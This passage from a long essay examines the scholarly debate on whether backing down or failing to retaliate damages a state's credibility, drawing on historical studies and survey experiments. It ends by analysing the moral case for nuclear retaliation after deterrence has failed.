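| | Stands firm | Backs down |
|---|---|---|
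| **An enemy** | Unwelcome, so explained by character | Welcome, so explained by circumstances |
| **An ally** | Welcome, so explained by circumstances | Unwelcome, so explained by character |

An enemy can therefore gain a reputation for resolve but will rarely get one for weakness. Mercer tested this on the crises before the First World War. When Germany backed down, Britain, France and Russia attributed the retreat to Germany's situation. If they considered its record at all, they thought Germany would be more likely to fight next time because it had already been humiliated. Press calls this the "never again" theory. If observers reason this way, they may find a defender's next threat more credible if it did not carry out the one that failed.

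The table leaves more room for retaliation than Mercer's conclusion that reputation is not worth fighting for. If enemies attribute firmness to character, carrying out a threat can convince them that the defender is resolute, even though holding back would not have made the defender look weak. In the break-even condition, restraint does not change the chance of a later attack, but retaliation might still lower it. Mercer's psychological theory mainly weakens one reason to retaliate, the fear of looking weak to enemies, which is what usually drives governments to act.

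Mercer's evidence about allies comes from the Korean War. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, believed that Western European governments were close to panic over whether the United States would respond. According to *Credibility and War Powers*, Mercer found in the records that Korea was fourth on the British Cabinet's agenda and that some ministers could not find the country on a map. He also found that the French worried the Americans would be too resolute and might start a world war over a place of little strategic importance. In an article quoted in *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel 2013), Mercer concludes that leaders do worry about their reputations but that their worries are often mistaken. The episode shows that Acheson misjudged his allies, but it is weaker evidence of what Moscow or Beijing, the governments Truman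 hoped to deter, would have concluded if the United States had stayed out.

Mercer also makes a purely logical argument, which is weaker. If Obama had let the Syrian attack go unpunished, Bashar al-Assad, the Syrian president, might have reasoned that Obama would not dare back down twice, which would make the next American threat more credible. But if Obama knew that Assad would think this, he could safely bluff, and if Assad knew that Obama knew, he could ignore the bluff. Mercer says this reasoning has no logical stopping point, so credibility arguments are self-defeating. In Kreps and Wilson's model, however, both sides allow for each other's reasoning, and a fight still makes the defender look stronger. The model shows that the reasoning can stop, so the sceptics have to rely on historical evidence instead.

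### Lessons from distant wars

Schelling's claim matters most for places where a country has little at stake, because reputation may be the only reason to fight there. In *Peripheral Visions* (1994), Hopf examined what Soviet leaders learned from such places, including Vietnam, Angola, Ethiopia, Afghanistan, Iran and Nicaragua. If commitments are interdependent, the American withdrawal from Vietnam should have encouraged the Soviet Union to test the United States in Europe or East Asia. Hopf found that Soviet leaders did not infer from the withdrawal that the United States lacked credibility there. He was less dismissive of cases where the Soviet side had lost ground. In his chapter headings, he calls the Middle East between 1967 and 1980 "a boon for deterrence", but adds that it proves the theory needs to be expanded.

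Vesna Danilovic reached a compatible result about *extended deterrence*, in which a state threatens to fight on behalf of somebody else. She found that the defender's interests in the dispute were a better predictor of whether deterrence would succeed than the defender's reputation. Reputation could still have some effect.

Jennifer Lind and Press applied the same reasoning to Syria in *Red Lines and Red Herrings* (2013). They thought it absurd that North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, would take American reluctance to stop a humanitarian disaster in Syria as permission to conquer a major American ally. The example is persuasive because the two cases have so little in common, but for the same reason it does not settle what Assad would have concluded about American warnings on chemical weapons.

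### A country that never bluffed

Most of this research is about whether retreating damages credibility, but a defender considering retaliation also needs to know whether following through improves it. In *It is Time to Drive a Stake into the Heart*, Pfundstein Chamberlain (2016) examined *compellent* threats in every international crisis involving the United States from 1945 to 2007. Compellent threats are meant to make a target change something it is already doing, whereas deterrent threats are meant to keep it from starting. The United States carried out its threat whenever a target refused an explicit compellent demand.

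Targets conceded in 55 per cent of the Cold War crises in which the United States made a compellent threat, but in only 25 per cent of such crises afterwards. If following through made later threats more effective, the United States' perfect record of doing so should have made targets more willing to concede over time. Attacking a particular country did not make it more compliant either. The United States bombed Libya in 1986, but Muammar Gaddafi still defied an American demand in 2011 to halt his advance on the rebel city of Benghazi. Iraq lost a war to an American-led coalition in 1991, but it resisted weapons inspections through the 1990s and refused to give in before the invasion of 2003.

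Much else changed when the Cold War ended, so the fall from 55 to 25 per cent does not show that following through is useless. The United States also made compellent threats more often, and it may have made them against more stubborn governments. More basically, Pfundstein Chamberlain's figures include no American bluffs for comparison. The United States' unbroken record did not guarantee success, but the figures cannot show what would have happened to its threats if it had broken that record.

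Iraq is more informative, because recordings captured after the invasion and interrogations of Saddam Hussein reveal what he was thinking. He believed that the United States would attack, but he resisted because he had survived earlier American attacks and doubted that Washington would do what was necessary to overthrow him. Pfundstein Chamberlain says the threat was credible and failed anyway. That is true, but Saddam plainly based both his expectation of an attack and his doubt that it would overthrow him on past American conduct.

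In *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016), a reply to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, she accepts much of this. She agrees that nobody would take American demands seriously if the United States never kept any commitment, and disputes only the idea that a country must carry out every threat now for its later threats to work. She also divides resolve into the willingness to start military action, to bear its costs, and to inflict violence on the opponent. The United States can easily show the first by bombing a weak state, but because it is so powerful, this reveals very little about the other two. So a defender that answers a terrible attack with a token strike, just to keep its word, may mostly show how little it is prepared to do.

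### Why leaders protect their own credibility

Press reports that the American and British decision-makers in the archives he studied worried constantly about their own reputations while ignoring the Soviet record. In a passage of *Calculating Credibility* quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"*, he observes that the same leaders who "do not use past actions to calculate their enemy's credibility" expect the enemy to judge them by their own past actions.

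Such worries partly drove President Ford's aggressive response in 1975, when Cambodian forces seized an American container ship, the *Mayaguez*, soon after the American defeat in Vietnam. Ford wanted to show that the United States still had the will to fight. If Hopf is right, Soviet leaders had never concluded that the country had lost that will.

The American Conservative suggests two explanations for the double standard. Leaders may think their opponents are more aggressive and less rational than they are, and so more likely to exploit any sign of weakness. Or they may fear that hard-liners at home will accuse them of damaging the country's credibility, whatever foreign governments believe. Both are plausible, and the second would explain why leaders keep worrying about credibility despite so much contrary evidence, since a president can lose an election for looking weak even if no enemy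 noticed. But the sceptics' view is hard to accept in one respect, because it requires experienced leaders to have been wrong for decades about how people in their own position think.

### If the sceptics are right

If observers judge threats only by present power and interests, the defender's rivals will consider its remaining missiles and its stake in the next dispute, not whether it carried out its threat in the last one. In the earlier example, the chance of a later attack stays at 30 per cent whether or not the defender destroys the attacker's cities, so by retaliating it would lose 10 and gain nothing. If the attacker strikes back and destroys some of the defender's missiles, the chance goes up.

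Staking the nation's reputation on retaliation would make no difference either. A president who had publicly sworn to retaliate could break the oath without emboldening anyone, so the oath would give him no reason to destroy cities. It would also have done nothing to prevent the attack. Press concludes that countries should not fight to build a reputation, because a threat is credible if and only if it promotes substantial interests and the country has enough power to carry it out.

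If retaliation would serve no interest once the attack was over, a potential attacker applying Press's two questions should expect the defender not to retaliate, and so should not believe the threat. However, the attacker may know that the defender's leaders care intensely about their credibility. Even if that concern is mistaken, it gives them a motive to retaliate, which the attacker has to take into account. Leaders who wrongly believe that their reputation depends on retaliating may therefore deter attacks that better-informed leaders would not. Once deterrence has failed, the same mistake could lead them to kill a great many people without gaining the benefit they expect.

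## What evidence is there that backing down invites later challenges?

Sceptics such as Press and Mercer doubt that observers judge a state by what it did last time. If they are right, many people have died to protect a reputation that made no difference. In 1965 a US Defense Department memo attributed 70 per cent of the justification for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation, and only 30 per cent to the direct benefits of saving South Vietnam from communism. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, cite the memo and ask why leaders would care so much about reputation if it had no effect. They think it more likely that the sceptics looked for its effects in the wrong places. Their earlier article, *Revisiting Reputation*, makes two objections to the sceptics' methods and then tests whether reputation matters, using nearly two centuries of disputes.

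### What past conduct says about interests

Press treated past conduct and present power and interests as competing explanations for why leaders believe a threat. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that nobody can observe another government's interests directly. One way to judge how much it cares about an island, or how many dead soldiers it will accept, is to look at what it did when somebody last challenged it. Likewise, in the chain-store model, a fight matters only because it changes what challengers believe about the defender's payoffs. A leader convinced by a past episode may say only that the enemy cares a great deal about the island, without mentioning the episode.

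Saddam Hussein doubted that Americans would tolerate heavy casualties, and said that the United States had left Lebanon in 1983 as soon as some marines were killed. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think that later events strengthened this belief, including the American decision not to march on Baghdad in 1991 and the withdrawal from Somalia after 1993. If he hadn't stated his reasons, a historian would have recorded only a judgement about American interests.

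Press accepted that if a leader used an adversary's record to assess its interests, that would be evidence that reputation matters. In practice, though, he mostly checked whether leaders cited earlier crises to justify their predictions.

The objection explains why the archives contain so few references to past behaviour. It explains less well why Soviet threats over Berlin became more credible as Khrushchev's bluffs accumulated, and the growth of the Soviet arsenal remains the better explanation for that. The objection also makes the reputation theory harder to refute, because the lack of references in the archives no longer counts against it. The theory's defenders therefore need some other kind of evidence.

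### Looking before the crisis

The other objection is that most of the sceptics' evidence comes from crises, when a challenge is already under way and leaders are trying to work out whether the other side will fight. By then, leaders have already included the other side's past conduct in their general view of it, and they have new information, such as its diplomats' statements and troop movements. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore expect reputation to matter most for *general deterrence*, which means discouraging challenges before a crisis begins.

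Their example is Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that Argentina had claimed for decades. Argentina's military government was confident that Britain would not respond with force. Its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, thought that Britain had always preferred to negotiate since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently over Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), where he believed it had abandoned 600,000 British subjects.

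The Argentines discussed this record before they invaded. After the invasion they often said that Britain didn't value the islands enough to fight for them, but they no longer said why they thought so. Reputation had helped to cause the war, but a historian who studied only the weeks between the invasion and the arrival of the British fleet would find no direct evidence that it had mattered.

Costa Méndez was wrong. The British didn't see the Falklands as just another colony, and they fought. So a reputation can affect what an opponent does even when it poorly predicts what the defender will do. The opponent also decides which past cases are relevant, so a British government that wanted to protect the Falklands in the 1970s would have had to guess that someone in Buenos Aires was drawing conclusions from Rhodesia.

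### Who gets into a crisis

The political scientist James Fearon identified another drawback of studying crises. Challengers choose whom to challenge, so crises are not a fair sample of the situations in which deterrence was at work. His *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) showed that if states make this choice rationally, threats issued after a challenge has begun tend to fail in just those cases where they are most credible.

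This sounds paradoxical, but an example shows how it happens. Suppose 100 potential challengers face a defender with a reputation for firmness, and another 100 face one they believe is soft. In each group, 20 want the prize enough to fight for it, and 80 are opportunists who will give up if they expect a fight.

- The opportunists leave the firm defender alone. The other 20 challenge it, and since they are willing to fight, its threats fail 20 times out of 20.
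- All 100 challenge the soft defender. It surprises them by threatening war, and half of the opportunists believe it and withdraw. Its threats therefore succeed 40 times out of 100.

The firm defender suffered 20 attacks, compared with 60 for the soft one, but anyone who looked only at crises would conclude that a reputation for firmness was harmful.

Selection affects the evidence about present interests as well as past conduct. In an earlier article, *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), Fearon argued that selection complicates the usual belief that threats work better when the defender has more at stake, because a challenger can often see those stakes before deciding whether to start a crisis. Selection may also explain Pfundstein Chamberlain's finding that most American demands failed after the Cold War, even though the United States had an unbroken record of carrying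 out its threats. Governments that the record could frighten may have given way before Washington had to threaten them.

When a threat fails despite the defender's strong reputation, the attacker is probably one of the determined 20, who expected a fight and attacked anyway. Retaliation would do little to change that attacker's beliefs. It might influence the opportunists, but they did not attack and so will not appear in any record of crises.

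### Two centuries of disputes

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo avoided the problem by counting how often disputes began. They used a standard data set of 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force and border violations to full-scale wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether one had started a dispute with the other. They excluded disputes started by the country whose reputation was in question, because a government that has backed down may start one to restore its image, as Clare and Danilovic had found long-standing rivals do.

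They then needed a record of past behaviour that observers could interpret in only one way. A state counted as having yielded if it gave in without using force, and as having won if the dispute escalated to force and it achieved all its aims. They left stalemates, compromises and lost wars out of both categories. Egypt, for example, lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973 on the battlefield, but arguably looked more resolute for having fought a stronger opponent. A state received a score of 1 in the year after it yielded or won, and the score fell by 0.1 each year until it reached zero after a decade.

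The analysis controlled for the two countries' capabilities, how democratic they were, whether they were neighbours or allies, whether either was a major power, and how long they had been at peace. It also controlled for how many disputes the potential target had been in over the previous ten years. This last control matters because a country that is in many disputes will yield more often and face more challenges, even if nobody learns anything from its behaviour. With this control, a country that had yielded the year before was a little over twice as likely to face a challenge, down from more than two and a half times as likely without it.

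| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not yielding for ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the country it yielded to | About 60 per cent higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, counting only new challenges over territory | More than fifteen times as high |
| No victory for ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50 per cent higher |

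Yielding over something other than territory had a much smaller effect on later territorial challenges, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo could not be confident that it had any. Countries whose leader had yielded and then left office faced about as many challenges as those whose leader had stayed.

The basic result also held in a different data set of international crises, and when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared each pair of countries only with itself over time. The effect is about as large as the difference between a pair with one fully autocratic government and a pair of full democracies. So there seems to be a pattern that Press's theory does not predict.

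These relative differences don't show whether the effect is large enough to fight for. A doubled risk could mean a rise of one percentage point, from 1 to 2 per cent, or of fifteen, from 15 to 30 per cent. The defender in the earlier example needed retaliation to cut the chance of another attack by more than ten points. Most militarised disputes are also far less serious than the attack in that example, so preventing one would justify much smaller losses.

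### Did anybody learn anything?

Pfundstein Chamberlain, replying in War on the Rocks, objects that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo never measured reputation. Their variable is how a state's last disputes ended, not what anyone believed about its resolve. She thinks they have shown only that states that are good at winning disputes get into fewer of them. She also doubts that all observers would draw the same lesson from a dispute, since even the parties often can't agree on who won. In a blog post, *The Credibility Myth Revisited*, she calls the findings invalid.

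That goes too far, because a government deciding whether to back down mainly wants to know whether more challenges will follow, and the study bears directly on that. But she has identified its main weakness, which is that yielding and later challenges might share a cause. Suppose a country's army is in chaos or its cabinet is about to collapse. It gives in to one neighbour this year and another challenges it next year because both can see the trouble, not because the second learned anything from the first dispute. The measure of capabilities, which combines population, economic output and military strength, would miss most such troubles. Comparing a pair of countries with itself over time removes lasting differences between pairs, but not the effect of a temporary weakness.

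The territorial result is some evidence against this explanation, because if challengers were only responding to general weakness, it should not matter so much what the country had yielded over. But a neighbour that wins one valley may come back for the next because it always wanted both, so a single unsettled quarrel could produce both the concession and the new challenge. I therefore put little weight on the figure of fifteen. The 60 per cent rise among countries outside the original dispute is smaller but better evidence, since those countries were not simply continuing the same quarrel.

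There may also be an error in the other direction, because governments that expect serious harm from backing down will try hard to avoid it. The historical cases will therefore include too many in which backing down was relatively safe, and the true average harm could be greater than they suggest.

### Experiments on how people judge resolve

An experiment can avoid these difficulties by randomly varying what participants are told about a country's past behavior. For *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018) recruited 1,804 Americans online and described a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. Some participants read that A had stood firm in its previous disputes with B, and others read that it had backed down. All participants then estimated how likely A was to back down this time.

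The quantity of interest was

θ = P(stands firm now | stood firm before) − P(stands firm now | backed down before)

where the vertical bar means "given that". If people ignored past conduct, θ would be zero. Participants put the chance that A would stand firm at 80 per cent if it had done so before and 35 per cent if it had not, so θ was 45 percentage points. The effect was about the same whether A was stronger than B, weaker or equal.

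An effect of reputation is easy to find with Country A, because participants knew almost nothing about it except its past conduct. Renshon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a detailed confrontation between the United States and Iran, based on a war game from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Participants could now draw on their existing beliefs about Iran, but its past conduct still moved their estimates from 32 to 66 per cent.

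Both experiments also varied whether the country had since changed its leader. In the first, A's past conduct still made a difference of about 35 points when the leader had changed. When the leader was the same, the difference grew by another 16 points if the leader had very little control over foreign policy, and by 24 points if the control was complete. In the Iran experiment, the corresponding increases were 5 and 11 points. Reputation therefore belonged mostly to the country and partly to the leader.

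Danielle Lupton's *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) concludes from experiments and case studies that leaders acquire their own reputations through their words and actions, although the country's existing reputation and its interest in the issue affect how observers interpret those words and actions. This need not conflict with the historical finding that a change of leader makes no clear difference, because a modest personal effect would be hard to detect in historical records, which are much noisier than experiments. Either way, a new president who inherits a failed threat should not expect observers to disregard it.

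*How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a description at random at the same time to estimate how much each one matters. American citizens relied heavily on a country's capabilities, its stakes, the signals it was sending and its past actions. These are roughly Press's two factors plus the two his opponents emphasise. A group of elite decision-makers agreed with the public about costly signals and also thought democracies less resolute than autocracies. The paper does not report the same agreement about past actions, whose importance Press's archival evidence puts in doubt.

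These experiments show that people readily judge a country by its record when they are shown it. A foreign minister in a real crisis has to remember the record unprompted, while considering many other things.

### From changed beliefs to changed behaviour

A large θ doesn't guarantee that anyone will behave differently. It measures how much past conduct changes beliefs about the defender, but the break-even condition depends on how much retaliation changes the chance of an attack. An observer may decide that a country is less resolute and still not want to attack it.

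Myrick and Wang (2026), in *Today Ukraine, Tomorrow Taiwan?*, distinguish three steps needed for a response in one crisis to deter a new challenger elsewhere. The challenger must revise its opinion of the defender, apply that opinion to the different crisis, and change what it wants to do as a result. In March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, they ran a survey experiment in China that presented the American response in different ways. Presenting the response as weak lowered respondents' opinion of American resolve but did not, in the end, change their attitudes towards Taiwan. The respondents do not decide whether to invade Taiwan, so the experiment can't establish what Beijing concluded, but it does show that people can lower their opinion of a defender's resolve without changing what they want to do in a different crisis.

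In *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026) asked 13,051 people in eleven countries near China to imagine a collision with a Chinese government ship or patrol, after which China demanded to arrest their side's commander. On average, they put the chance of China using force at 64 per cent. People who thought China more powerful gave higher estimates, as Press would expect, but so did people who disliked China, and the two effects were similar in size. This fits Mercer's view that enemies easily gain a reputation for firmness. Alternatively, people may dislike China because they expect it to use force.

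This survey's averages offer little support for a strong effect of past conduct. Chubb and colleagues classed Vietnam, India and the Philippines as countries against which China had used force. Their citizens put the chance of force at 68, 58 and 63 per cent, and India's figure was the lowest of all eleven countries. People also thought economic punishment about as likely as military force, although China has punished many countries economically in recent years and has not fought a large war for decades. Comparing a few very different countries is a crude test, but these results would be surprising if a record of follow-through dominated people's judgements.

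Chubb and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wayne and others in which groups tended to see adversaries as more resolute than individuals did. If cabinets behave like those groups, a defender that holds back may look less weak to a foreign government than to a person answering a survey alone.

### Yielding is different from not retaliating

None of this research directly tests whether a defender invites later challenges by not carrying out a threat that has failed. In the historical study, yielding means giving an opponent what it demands without using force. In the earlier example, the attacker took a port and an air base that the defender did not hand over and may have fought hard to keep. If the defender now decides not to destroy the attacker's cities, that decision would not count as yielding under this definition.

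After Argentina invaded the Falklands, Britain sent a fleet and recovered the islands without bombing Argentina's cities. Defending its territory in this way did about as much as Britain could have done to correct the belief that it would not fight for the islands. A defender that can do the same can answer many of the fears about looking weak without carrying out a threat against civilians.

The finding about victories is no easier to apply. A state that has just won a war has shown both strength and resolve, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo accept that either could discourage challengers. Destroying cities after the fighting has ended wins nothing back and uses up weapons. Observers could interpret it in several ways, so it would probably belong with the ambiguous outcomes that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left out of their two categories. In earlier statistical work, Paul Huth and his co-authors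 found that a conciliatory state often did worse in its next confrontation with the same opponent, but they frequently found that a bullying state did worse too.

Even a forceful response may not send a clear message. In August 2022, Chinese officials and state media warned of dire consequences if Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. After she went anyway, China held unprecedented military exercises around the island and fired dozens of ballistic missiles into the sea. Chubb and colleagues note that many foreign observers saw this as proof that China was willing to use force over Taiwan, while others concluded that it was unwilling to carry out its threats.

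Restraint can be just as ambiguous. After Obama decided not to bomb Syria in 2013, the Syrian government agreed to dismantle its chemical weapons programme. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo ask whether the United States looked irresolute for not attacking or resolute for getting the weapons removed. *Fighting for Credibility*, a study of American conflicts with weaker states from 1991 to 2013, argues that reputation played a role in the Syrian crisis. Some American critics blamed Obama's restraint for Russia's later invasion of Ukraine, but the Russian foreign-policy editor Fyodor Lukyanov, whom Pfundstein Chamberlain quotes in War on the Rocks, said the two crises "had nothing to do with one another".

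A government's motive for retaliating also affects how much others can learn from the retaliation. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022) point out in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that irresolute leaders who expect more crises have a reason to bluff, like the weak defender in the chain-store model, so fighting is weaker evidence of real resolve. Leaders are less likely to be acting for show when the immediate stakes are very high, which is why Goldfien and colleagues think even purely domestic decisions can be revealing. In their main experiment, violently suppressing protests at home affected a leader's reputation for resolve abroad as much as fighting in an earlier international crisis, though in a supplementary experiment no domestic choice was quite as informative.

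By this reasoning, a president who says he is retaliating to protect the nation's credibility weakens the evidence of his resolve, because an irresolute president would retaliate for the same reason. He has still shown that he will accept the consequences of retaliating, so observers may learn something, but less than if he had no audience in mind.

Retaliation could even make a country look less resolute later. In research described in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026), Joshua Schwartz argues that fighting can cause a backlash among the public and leaders that makes the country less willing to fight again. He thinks this is most likely when the country aims to overthrow a government, has few direct security interests at stake, faces high costs, or loses. Vietnam is his main example. A single missile strike might avoid such a backlash,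 unless it provoked a long war.

### What both camps can accept

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Pfundstein Chamberlain accepts that a country's general record probably matters, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reject the strong version of Schelling's theory. Schelling thought the loss of 30,000 American lives in Korea was "undoubtedly worth it" for the effect on Soviet expectations. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo consider losses on that scale excessive for today's United States, which in their view no longer has an adversary comparable to the Soviet Union.

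In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2021) see recent books as a step towards agreeing that reputation matters and working out when it matters most. They complain that researchers still know too little about the psychology of the people who judge reputations, and focus too narrowly on resolve. They would also prefer to ask what a reputation is for. This question is useful after a deterrent threat fails, because a reputation for holding territory and a reputation for punishing those who attack it may require different actions from the defender.

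No one in the debate thinks reputation is a country's only means of deterrence. Duck of Minerva's *How the Iran War harms U.S. deterrence* (2026) reports a survey from 2022 and 2023 in which about a hundred former American officials ranked five ways of deterring China. They ranked strong alliances and conventional forces above standing firm in disputes with other countries. The average score for standing firm fell from 2.9 to 2.4 out of 5 when the question added that it would weaken America's ability to deny China a quick success. These are American opinions about what impresses Beijing, and the groups were small, but a separate survey of scholars gave similar results.

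Both camps can also accept that lessons from one case are most likely to be applied to similar cases. If anyone learns from the defender's response, it is likely to be the same attacker, considering another attack on the same territory. A defender worried about that attacker could use the resources that retaliation would require to rebuild the air base instead, which would improve its position whether the attacker judges it by its record or by its power.

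## Who would be left to learn from nuclear retaliation?

A defender can rebuild an air base or worry about future attackers only if its country survives. The attack in the example was modest by nuclear standards. After a heavier attack, the defender would have less left for a reputation to protect, and its retaliation would probably be heavier too.

The break-even condition shows what this does to the argument, once we split the cost of retaliating into two parts. One is the chance, *r*, that retaliation provokes a further strike. The other is the harm, *H*, to the people in the target cities, multiplied by the weight, *w*, that the defender gives to harm done to them. If *L* is what the defender still has to lose, retaliation pays only if

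(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *r* × *L* + *w* × *H*

and dividing by *L* gives

*p* − *q* > *r* + *w* × *H*/*L*

A ruined country has less left to protect by deterring future attackers, but it also has less to lose from a further strike, and these effects cancel out. The harm that retaliation does to the enemy's people is no smaller when the defender is ruined. In the table, *r* is 10 per cent, as in the earlier example, and the other figures are invented.

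| Attack on the defender | Left to lose (*L*) | Harm done by a matching strike on cities (*H*) | Drop needed if *w* is 1/100 | Drop needed if *w* is 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited strike | 100 | 50 | 10.5 points | 15 points |
| Large attack, state survives | 50 | 500 | 20 points | 110 points (impossible) |
| Defender destroyed | 0 | 5,000 | No drop is enough | No drop is enough |

Even a very callous defender, one that gives foreign lives a hundredth of the weight it gives its own, needs nearly twice as large a drop in the second row as in the first.

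### A limited strike in a continuing war

Suppose the attacker has fired one nuclear missile at the air base and the two armies are still fighting. Within hours or days, the attacker will decide whether to fire another. The reputation argument for retaliating is strongest here, because the next challenge would come from the same attacker in the same dispute, and the attacker will certainly notice what the defender does. It may have believed that the defender would never use a nuclear weapon, and retaliation would correct that belief. Other nuclear states would be watching too. Allies that rely on the defender's promise to fight for them would learn whether it will use these weapons even to defend itself. If the war stops there, the defender will survive to benefit from the reputation it has gained.

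Kenny thought that condition far too uncertain to rely on. In *The Logic of Deterrence* he argues that even a carefully limited strike would be "an act of reckless folly" against an enemy ready to launch massive retaliation. Defenders of such strikes reply that neither side would want the war to escalate. Kenny answers that a catastrophe can be a good reason for holding back even if it is not certain. He adds that if the enemy did hold back, it would do so for fear of an all-out assault on its population, which these same defenders say they would never carry out because it would be immoral.

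In this situation, retaliation could either prevent or provoke the launch of the same missile. The net effect on the chance of launch is what matters, and nobody has any experience from which to estimate it.

The attacker also has to understand what the retaliation means. Kenny cites Paul Bracken, who wrote in a 1983 study of nuclear command that American commanders who lost contact with their superiors in wartime would have authority to fire on their own. A Soviet government that wanted to surrender might have had to negotiate with five separate commands. A missile launched by an officer who has been out of contact for two days is poor evidence of his government's resolve. American strategy at the time also called for early strikes on the Soviet leadership's means of command, which would have disabled the leaders who were supposed to draw the lesson and order a halt.

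The defender also does not have to hit a city to prove that it is willing to use a nuclear weapon. It could explode one over an uninhabited area as a demonstration. Kenny accepts that this would be morally defensible in the abstract, though it might be intolerably provocative in practice. It might also suggest that the defender is unwilling to kill anyone with a nuclear weapon.

### A large attack that leaves a working state

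Now suppose that dozens of cities and bases are gone, but the defender still has a government, some farmland and a few missile submarines. Many observers remain. The attacker's leaders may be unharmed, and other nuclear states and the defender's allies may not have been hit. If the defender destroys the attacker's cities, they will all learn that the defender answers a massive attack in kind.

This lesson would be of limited use to the defender, because a wrecked country is more likely to face demands over a border province or a fishing ground than a second attack on the same scale. Observers apply lessons mainly to similar cases, and such disputes are unlike a nuclear attack. A neighbour that wanted the province would probably care more about how many missiles the defender had left, and firing them at cities would reduce that number.

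Lewis (1986), in *Buy like a MADman, use like a NUT*, explains why the remaining missiles might be enough. A burglar who considers robbing a man with a tiger stays away because nobody can be sure what a tiger will do. He does not work out what it would do at each step or whether its owner has an incentive to release it. Lewis thinks that nuclear arsenals deter in the same way, through what they could do, whatever their owners intend or declare. If so, the surviving submarines would protect the defender about as well whether or not it had carried out its threat. The attack would have shown that this kind of deterrence can fail, but it would have shown the same about the threat against cities.

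Lewis thought the defender should fire back, but at the enemy's remaining nuclear weapons and never at its cities. It should even accept a less effective attack to kill fewer people. His reason was that even after tens of millions have died, it is worth saving tens of millions more, and trying to destroy some of the enemy's unfired missiles is better than waiting to see what the enemy does with them. Such a strike would show observers that the defender was still willing to fight, so the defender could gain much of whatever value a reputation still has without attacking a city. The strike would still kill a great many people because, as Lewis concedes, too many live downwind of the missiles.

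### When the defender is gone

In the worst case, the attack has destroyed the defender as a state, leaving only a submarine crew at sea. The crew's missiles may show the attacker that it misjudged its victim, but the attacker will never deal with that victim again. This is the last round of the chain-store game, in which a defender that loses by fighting has no reason to fight. Some of the defender's citizens will have survived abroad, but they have no territory for a reputation to protect. The defender's leaders should have wanted the crew not to fire if they cared even slightly about the people in the enemy's cities, and would have been indifferent if they did not care at all.

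One could reply that retaliation benefits the countries that survive. If a state that destroys another with nuclear weapons is destroyed in return, future governments will see that a nuclear attack isn't worthwhile, and the norm against it will be stronger.

This argument should be taken seriously because no state has ever used nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed state. The first case would be almost the only evidence of what follows such an attack, and governments might study it for centuries.

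But the argument no longer concerns the defender's reputation, because no defender is left whose behaviour anyone needs to predict. Observers could instead learn about other nuclear states. If one country retaliates after losing everything, France or India might too, but that inference holds only to the extent that they resemble the country that fired. The equivalent in the chain-store game would be a bankrupt chain that, with no business left to protect, starts one last price war, perhaps out of public spirit, to make shopkeepers elsewhere more afraid of its competitors.

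A government that retaliates for the sake of strangers not yet born cannot reasonably value strangers in the target cities at a hundredth of its own people. Suppose retaliation would kill 20 million people, and a later nuclear war elsewhere would kill 200 million. If every life counts equally, retaliation must lower the chance of that war by more than 10 percentage points to save more lives than it takes, in expectation. It could conceivably do so, but it could also make the war more likely. The norm against using nuclear weapons rests on a shared belief that their use is wrong as well as an expectation that it will be punished, and destroying more cities might persuade later governments that this is how nuclear states normally behave.

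Surviving countries also have an interest in the norm, and they would have time to find out who had ordered the attack. They could isolate the attacker, disarm it or put its leaders on trial. To justify retaliating in defense of the norm, the submarine's captain would have to be confident that these measures would fail or that destroying cities would add much to them, and he would be in a bad position to know either.

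### What a commander could know

In practice, he would not know which of these situations he was in. Lewis argues in *Devil's bargains and the real world* that, because of this ignorance, the paradox of deterrence has nothing to do with actual American nuclear policy. The paradox is that it is right to intend a retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out, and it arises only if retaliation would foreseeably be useless. Lewis accepts that retaliation might be useless, but thinks it preposterous that anyone could know this at the time.

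He asks what a president would know after a large attack. The president would know roughly where some of the many nuclear explosions had been. He would have much less idea of what was left, and could not tell whether he still had a country to protect. He might not know which way the wind was blowing the fallout, or whether plague and anarchy would kill more people than the blasts.

He also would not know what would protect it. Lewis thinks surrender might be best. But the enemy would still have unfired missiles, and destroying them might save millions of people. A measured tit-for-tat reply might be the best hope of stopping the war. Destroying certain resources might prevent the enemy from dominating afterwards. Any of these strikes could also provoke a further attack and kill vast numbers of people for nothing. Lewis concludes that launching a counterattack "might well be right", in the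 sense of being the best gamble on the evidence. He compares the decision to one faced by someone who has locked the only supply of an antitoxin in a safe during an epidemic and forgotten the combination. Dialling the correct digits would open the safe at once, but the person doesn't know them, so the right thing to do is to look for a safecracker.

All of the purposes on Lewis's list are about surviving the present war and its aftermath, so they give a defender reasons to fire that do not depend on its reputation with future opponents. Those reasons disappear if the enemy has no weapons left and the fighting is over. Not knowing that a strike would be useless is also not enough to justify it, because a strike that will certainly kill millions needs good grounds to think it would help.

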